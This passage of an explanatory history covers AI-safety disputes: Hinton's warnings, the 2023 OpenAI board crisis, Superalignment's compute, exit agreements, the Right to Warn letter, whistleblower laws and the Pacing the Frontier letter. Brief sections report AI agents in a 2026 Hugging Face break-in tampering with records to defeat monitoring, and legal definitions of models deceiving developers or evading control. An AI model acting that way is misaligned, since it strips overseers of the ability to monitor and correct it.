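In 2023 Hinton thought the companies' own researchers were most likely to work out how to keep control of AI, because they could experiment on it as they built it. He wanted governments involved mainly in problems such as fake videos. By June 2025 he was putting more weight on the companies' incentives, complaining that they had to maximise profits, which was "not what you want from the people developing this stuff". He called for strong regulation, but still thought nobody would stop development. He put the chance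 that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, which he called a gut feeling. He guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at almost everything, was 10 to 20 years away.

In September 2026, Hinton co-wrote a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, and on 16 September he briefed members of Congress at the Capitol in a closed session hosted by Bernie Sanders. The other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people acted. "We need to slow down," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl".

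Asked how long lawmakers had, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He meant a deadline for safeguards and was not predicting that superintelligence would arrive by then, though he noted that many researchers now expected it within a few years. He did not publicly explain how he had arrived at one year. His call to slow down was a change from 2023, when he had treated the pace of development as something nobody could change and asked only for more work on safety.

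The lawmakers who came took him seriously. Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of the last few minutes in which people could still meaningfully control AI agents. But almost all the lawmakers there were Democrats. Sanders had invited both parties, but Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who attended, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Kennedy thought even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species deserved serious attention, but he did not think Congress was ready to seek a global solution.

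## Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI board (2023–2024)

When Hinton left Google, he could only try to persuade people, but his former student Ilya Sutskever had real power at OpenAI. He led its research as chief scientist, and as one of six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company, he could vote to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 with Sutskever's vote. Within five days, Sutskever had signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman had his job back.

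### Five days in November

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said so under oath in October 2025, in testimony posted online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had made no plans because removal did not seem feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough. Sutskever's allies were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting.

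On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman on a video call after giving him a few minutes' notice. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned from the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

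Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both. Sutskever testified that this made him "very unhappy" and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, but the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

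By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab of their own. That day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported his statement that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted against Altman to keep his seat.

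### What Sutskever told the other directors

Much of the evidence about motive comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever about a 52-page memo he had written for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley after they asked him for supporting screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever told a lawyer that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

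The memo was mostly about management. In one section, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Press reports at the time said Altman had also reduced Sutskever's role that October. Sutskever's objections, like those of Anthropic's founders, mixed personal grievance with principle.

Safety came up in a dispute over a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. But under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that review, and that he now realised he hadn't known whether Altman wanted it to.

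Most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked them with Kwon or others named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

Other witnesses at the trial in May 2026 supported the general picture. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony is first-hand, but it doesn't independently confirm the memo, since she was its main source. Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that Sutskever's approach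 to her had been a starting point, Click2Houston (2026) reports. She also had her own complaints, saying in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and had not told it beforehand about the release of ChatGPT.

Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had lied.

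### Safety, pace and the Q* letter

None of this shows that Sutskever voted to remove Altman in order to slow AI down. Shear said soon after his appointment that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for a new board committee. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion and never published a full report, but Sutskever's sworn account fits it fairly well.

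Safety may still explain why Altman's candour mattered so much. Part-time directors can't inspect a training run, so they depend on what the chief executive tells them about models and safety tests. If they can't trust him about office politics, they have reason to doubt what he says about dangerous models. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He agreed that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

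On the day of Altman's return in November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which they thought could threaten humanity. The system could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters' sources listed the letter among several grievances behind the dismissal, but the agency had not seen it, and The Verge's source said the board had never received one. Such a letter may exist, but Toner and Sutskever have both since described the reasons for the dismissal under oath, and their accounts centre on Altman's conduct, which is enough to explain the vote without a secret breakthrough.

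### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody seriously disputed it. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and investors could not vote them out. But they still needed employees to keep working and investors to keep funding the company.

Many employees held shares in the commercial company that the nonprofit controlled, and were about to get a chance to sell some of them in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Thrive and Microsoft both pressed for his return. Microsoft's offer of jobs under Altman, with plenty of computing power, then let the staff threaten to leave without risking unemployment. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

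In Hirschman's terms, almost the whole workforce threatened exit to defeat an objection from the top. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

It is hard to know how much of this was about money. Some employees admired Altman, some probably thought the board had behaved unfairly, and Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who hadn't would have stood out. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, denied that he had worried about losing it. CTech quotes him explaining why he changed sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

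He and Toner had disagreed about whether that would matter. After the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense if the mission is to protect humanity and the company has become a danger to it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. If a board is unwilling to lose the company, it can't hold out when employees are prepared to leave.

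Critics of the board blame its incompetence more than anyone's financial interests. Altman told the court that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had rushed, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. Even Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors were not close-knit either. Toner had published an article in October that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he had at one point supported removing her from the board.

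The criticism of the process is largely right, whatever one thinks of the decision. The directors asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular leader and gave only one vague phrase as a reason. They had kept the evidence secret so that Altman could not stop them, but this left them with little to show the staff when they needed support. Murati, their main source, was no help because by Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back.

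A better-prepared board might have won over some employees and perhaps held out longer. It would still have faced investors who wanted Altman back and a workforce whose savings depended on the company's growth. Those pressures would probably be stronger in a dispute about pace, because a slowdown could directly reduce the value of everyone's shares.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

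Sutskever also tried to make AI safer through research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by him and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Labs train models partly by having people judge their answers, which breaks down when the answers become too complicated for people to judge. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, test it thoroughly, and then run it on a large scale to work out how to control systems smarter than people. It hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years.

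In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak AI model stood in for the human judge. A model at about the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, labeled training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 learned from these error-filled labels and still did much better than the weaker model. With an extra method that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This suggested that a weak supervisor can draw out abilities it doesn't have, although GPT-4 still fell short of what it could do with correct labels. The method worked much less well for judging which chatbot answers people would prefer.

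This work needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. That fixed the amount at the July 2023 level, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could check. Sutskever, the person best placed to insist on the promise, had lost his board seat in the November settlement.

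He announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Their public explanations were very different. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with his memo, but he may have wanted to leave on good terms or avoid damaging a company he still cared about.

On 17 May Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He wanted the company to devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He took a risk by writing this, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could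 lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. By then the company had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

Leike's complaint is better evidence than the board crisis that OpenAI was giving safety less than it had said it would. Every research team at a lab wants more chips, and a safety researcher will naturally think safety deserves more of them, but Leike was complaining about a specific public promise, and other people who knew the team backed him up.

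### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, they wanted to build a safe superintelligence without letting commercial interests compromise it. At its launch the company planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Unlike Anthropic, it planned to sell nothing until it had a superintelligence to offer.

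Sutskever said under oath that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that better suited a new company. He described the company's purpose as "a new and different kind of research" and did not mention leaving in protest. He had also become less hopeful about finding the right person to lead such a project. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

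His views on pace have shifted since the launch. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put more weight on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of leading labs asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In a comment beside his signature, he wrote that people could enjoy the benefits of an intelligence explosion and manage its risks, but only if they built the tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities" before those tools were needed.

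In 2024 Sutskever relied on one company's ability to keep its own safety work ahead, but by 2026 he was asking for tools that could pace the whole frontier. He did not offer to slow his own lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in the meantime. On 27 July Nvidia announced a partnership that will give SSI access to its new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Xataka puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, said the company might be about to unveil its first product.

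## The "Right to Warn" letter, exit agreements and whistleblower law (2024–2026)

The exit agreements that made Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI risky became public on the day he posted it, 17 May 2024. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to her report, which Willison (2024) quoted. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week. In June, a group of current and former lab employees published a letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks, and lawmakers have since granted a small part of what the letter requested.

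### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which worked much like shares. The units vested over time, so an employee who stayed long enough came to own them. In exit papers from OpenAI (2024), the company told an employee who had resigned to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units.

Companies often offer departing staff extra severance pay for signing a document like this, and anyone who refuses doesn't get it. OpenAI offered only the units the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

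Employees who signed gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation. They also promised never to make disparaging statements calculated to harm its reputation. They could discuss the terms only with their immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser, and were liable if any of those people disclosed them. If they breached the agreement, OpenAI could take back the units and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

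A calm remark that AI was advancing too fast might not have counted as disparagement. But a former employee could find out only by making the remark and waiting to see whether OpenAI objected, with much of their savings at stake. It was also hard to ask former colleagues how they read the clause, because everyone who signed had promised to keep it secret.

### Kokotajlo refuses and OpenAI backs down

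Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He expected to lose his vested shares as well as the unvested ones that anyone gives up by leaving a lab early, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in 2026. Kokotajlo wrote online that his vested shares probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He had no particular accusation ready when he refused the exit agreement, but he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Refusing preserved his right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing the confidential facts behind it. He has given his opinion often since, including before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

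Altman replied to the Vox report on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Four days later Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his account, including one from April 2023 that carried his signature. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk, and that the leaked papers showed a pattern of pressuring people to sign.

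Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, since a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause, but at least one former employee was sure that he had. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI staff filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a direct competitor. His accusation resembles Sutskever's, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it is true.

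On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, so the promise covered people like Kokotajlo. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now, according to NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, named as general counsel in the 2024 exit papers and by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

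Even if Altman was right that OpenAI had never taken anyone's units, the agreements may have worked as intended. The company needed to carry out its threat only if somebody spoke, and nobody knows how many people decided not to.

### A complaint to the financial regulator

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting problems to regulators. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements, and a letter of 1 July urged the SEC's chair to enforce those rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, obtained a copy and wrote to Altman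 on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally permitted disclosures to regulators (Grassley (2024)).

The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) claimed that OpenAI's contracts "block employees" from raising safety concerns with federal regulators. The exit papers support only a weaker claim, because they expressly allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency. But signatories gave up the right to money from certain claims an agency might pursue on their behalf. Another paragraph, which did not mention regulators, barred them from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. A good lawyer could probably have reconciled this with the paragraph on agencies, but an anxious researcher without legal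 advice might well have decided to say nothing.

### What the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign under his own name. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the letter.

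The named signatories came mostly from safety and governance. Nanda studies what happens inside neural networks, and William Saunders had been on the Superalignment team. As usual, the line between safety and capabilities work was blurred. Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright had helped write the paper behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which was trained to follow instructions. But none of the named signatories was known mainly for making models larger or more capable, though the six anonymous ones may have included such people.

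They based their case on a gap in the law. AI companies knew a great deal that outsiders did not about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share it with governments. Their staff could have disclosed it, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower law didn't help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". An engineer who reports that her company is lawfully building something it may not be able to control has much less protection than one who reports that a factory is illegally dumping waste.

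The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
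4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth is by far the boldest. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until one did.

The letter contained no specific allegation against any company, and the interviews around it added little. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* is that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. He also called OpenAI reckless. Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more. That is plausible, but it is equally plausible that they had nothing more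 to say. The argument about the law doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because a channel for reporting dangers is useful even if nobody has found a danger yet.

### Who California's law covers

California passed the first big AI law to deal with this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The number has probably grown since, as labs have trained larger models.

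Most of the new whistleblower protection is for "covered employees". The legal website FindLaw gives the definition: employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes injury, death or loss of property.
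- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This partly meets what the letter's signatories wanted. But a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The danger must also involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or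 user.

These limits leave out some obvious disasters. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes the risk of a cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large, and the risk from a model likely to cause hundreds of deaths one at a time. The Institute also worries that employees will keep quiet because nobody can calculate such risks precisely. By contrast, New York's whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person.

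The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the definitions could be to apply. The agents tried to tamper with records, which looks like deception meant to defeat monitoring, and they did so during a test of hacking skill, not one designed to provoke deception. To report it as a critical safety incident, an employee would still have had to argue that it showed a materially higher risk of mass death or enormous damage.

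### How SB 53 protects people who report

The protection applies when a covered employee makes a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to retaliation such as dismissal, the company must produce "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation will discourage other employees from speaking up.

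Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give each person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to rely on private conversations and screenshots from one executive. Such a channel might have given them more information, though only about catastrophic risks and breaches of the law.

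The channel may not keep employees anonymous. If only a few dozen people can use it, a manager may be able to guess who wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. If her sincere report turns out to be poorly supported and her name gets out, she may have no claim under this part of the law.

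Lawyers disagree about the penalties for retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, warns of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and of suits for damages. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the $1 million limit applies to other parts of SB 53 and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation over which remedies are available, because the new sections do not clearly provide for damages. If the Institute is right about the fine, an employee's lawsuit would be a greater risk to a company than a state penalty.

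Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Labs often hire contractors to test models for dangers, so the change excluded some of the people best placed to notice a problem. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

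SB 53 may do more for ordinary staff through an older law, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protected any employee who reported a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. Because SB 53 gave companies new legal duties, that protection now covers employees who report suspected breaches of those duties too. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Following a published framework was previously voluntary. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

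### The federal bill and the European directive

On 15 May 2025 Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Under the bill, staff could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI. Reports could go to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or someone inside the company. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it covers contractors and former employees whatever their role.

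The remedies are stronger too. A whistleblower who won would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. If the Department of Labor didn't decide her complaint within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, as OpenAI's exit papers would have done.

But the bill is not law. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups later urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, updated in June 2026, still listed no action after the referral.

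In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which matters because couples in the industry often work at the same or rival labs. It can protect someone who goes to a newspaper, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or if the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. But the protection depends on a suspected breach. The Act requires makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that skipped the assessment could be in breach, while one that did it properly and then sped up development might not be. The directive would also mainly help staff in Europe, and most frontier training teams work in California.

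### What the labs promise their own staff

Some labs have made promises that go beyond the law. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation and gives staff several ways to report problems, including an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy included an anonymous process for reporting breaches. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, which is close to the letter's first principle. Neither company promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information, which was the letter's fourth principle.

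These promises help most when someone thinks the company is breaking its own rules, and less when she thinks the rules are too weak, because her managers can then reply that the company has followed them. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### A researcher who thinks her lab is moving too fast

Suppose a pretraining researcher in San Francisco is planning the next training run at a lab that counts as a large developer under SB 53. She has watched the scores climb and believes each new model arrives before anyone understands the last one. She has seen no breach of the law or of the lab's published policies. She could take her concern to her manager, a regulator or a newspaper.

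SB 53 probably does not cover a capabilities researcher, because her job is to make the model more capable, not to manage the risk of safety incidents. She could argue that it does, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident and she may share responsibility for keeping the weights safe. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover a large part of a lab's staff, including anyone with security duties, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. The courts may have to decide. If her lab also asks her to check new models for dangerous abilities, her case is much stronger.

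Even if she is covered, she would need reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger. "We are moving too fast" doesn't describe one; she would need to believe something closer to "this model is likely to escape our monitoring, and many people could die if it does". Section 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job, but only if she suspected a breach of the law, and she doesn't. The table summarizes her legal position.

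| Law | She tells her manager | She tells a regulator | She tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's new protection | Probably none: she may not be covered, and her concern is too general | Probably none, for the same reasons | None stated, even in an emergency |
| Section 1102.5 | None without a suspected breach | None without a suspected breach | None stated |
| Federal bill, if passed | Only if she can point to a specific danger the lab is failing to address | The same, and she could also go to Congress | None stated |
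| EU directive, if she worked in Europe | None without a suspected breach | None without a suspected breach | None without a suspected breach, and only in limited circumstances with one |

The result would be different if she learned that her lab had skipped a test promised in its published framework. Section 1102.5 would then protect her, whatever her job title, when she told her manager or the attorney general. If a model had deceived its monitors in a way that counted as a critical safety incident and the lab had not reported it in time, she could report that failure too. If she only thought the promised tests were useless, the result would not change.

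She can still tell her manager what she thinks, and many managers would welcome it. She can also tell a newspaper that the lab is moving too fast without revealing a secret. But the law gives her little protection if the lab fires her for speaking up, since American employers can usually fire people for any reason the law does not forbid. She is in most danger if she backs up her opinion with internal test results or training plans. The public could then judge her claim properly, but she would be breaking her confidentiality agreement.

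### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Bloomberg notes that confidentiality agreements are normal in technology companies. A pretraining researcher knows things that rivals would pay a great deal for, such as how her lab selects its data or uses its chips more efficiently. If she published them to prove that her lab was moving too fast, she could help its competitors catch up and speed up the race.

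Security is an even stronger reason. A detailed account of how to steal a model, or of how a model evaded its monitors, might help thieves before the lab had fixed the weakness. A leak can also mislead, because one alarming test result may look different beside fifty reassuring ones, and the lab may be unable to publish those without revealing more secrets.

These arguments make a much stronger case for agreements that protect information than for agreements that forbid criticism. A former employee can call OpenAI reckless without revealing how it trains its models. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that trade secrets need protection, and their first principle would not have exposed any. Some companies also define secrets very broadly. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers included forecasts, policies, staffing and "philosophies" among their examples of proprietary information, so a researcher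 could have broken the agreement by describing how the company thought about risk.

When information really is secret, companies can reasonably prefer that a worried employee take it to the board or a regulator, who can check it without publishing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, says he tried something like this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about what he considered terrible security at the company and, after a serious incident, shared it with the board. He says OpenAI reprimanded him and then looked for a reason to fire him. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking, and he maintains that what he shared contained nothing confidential. His account alone can't settle why he lost his job, but if he is right about the reprimand, going to the board was risky even for someone trying to protect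 the company's secrets.

Regulators may not be able to do much about the warnings they receive. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general can receive a report of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to act on it unless the company has broken the law. The state office that collects incident reports lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and neither has to guarantee to keep a whistleblower's name confidential. Companies that don't want their staff to go to the press therefore have a reason to support stronger regulators, because a researcher is more likely to report privately if she thinks somebody can act on her report.

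## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026)

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Two years earlier, thirteen people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Researchers who think their lab is moving too fast take less of a risk if hundreds of colleagues say so with them, and less still if their chief scientist joins them.

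### What the signatories asked for

The signatories begin by noting that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. This passage covers self-improvement, loss of control and pace, three worries that people tend to treat as one.

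They also argue that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is for the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

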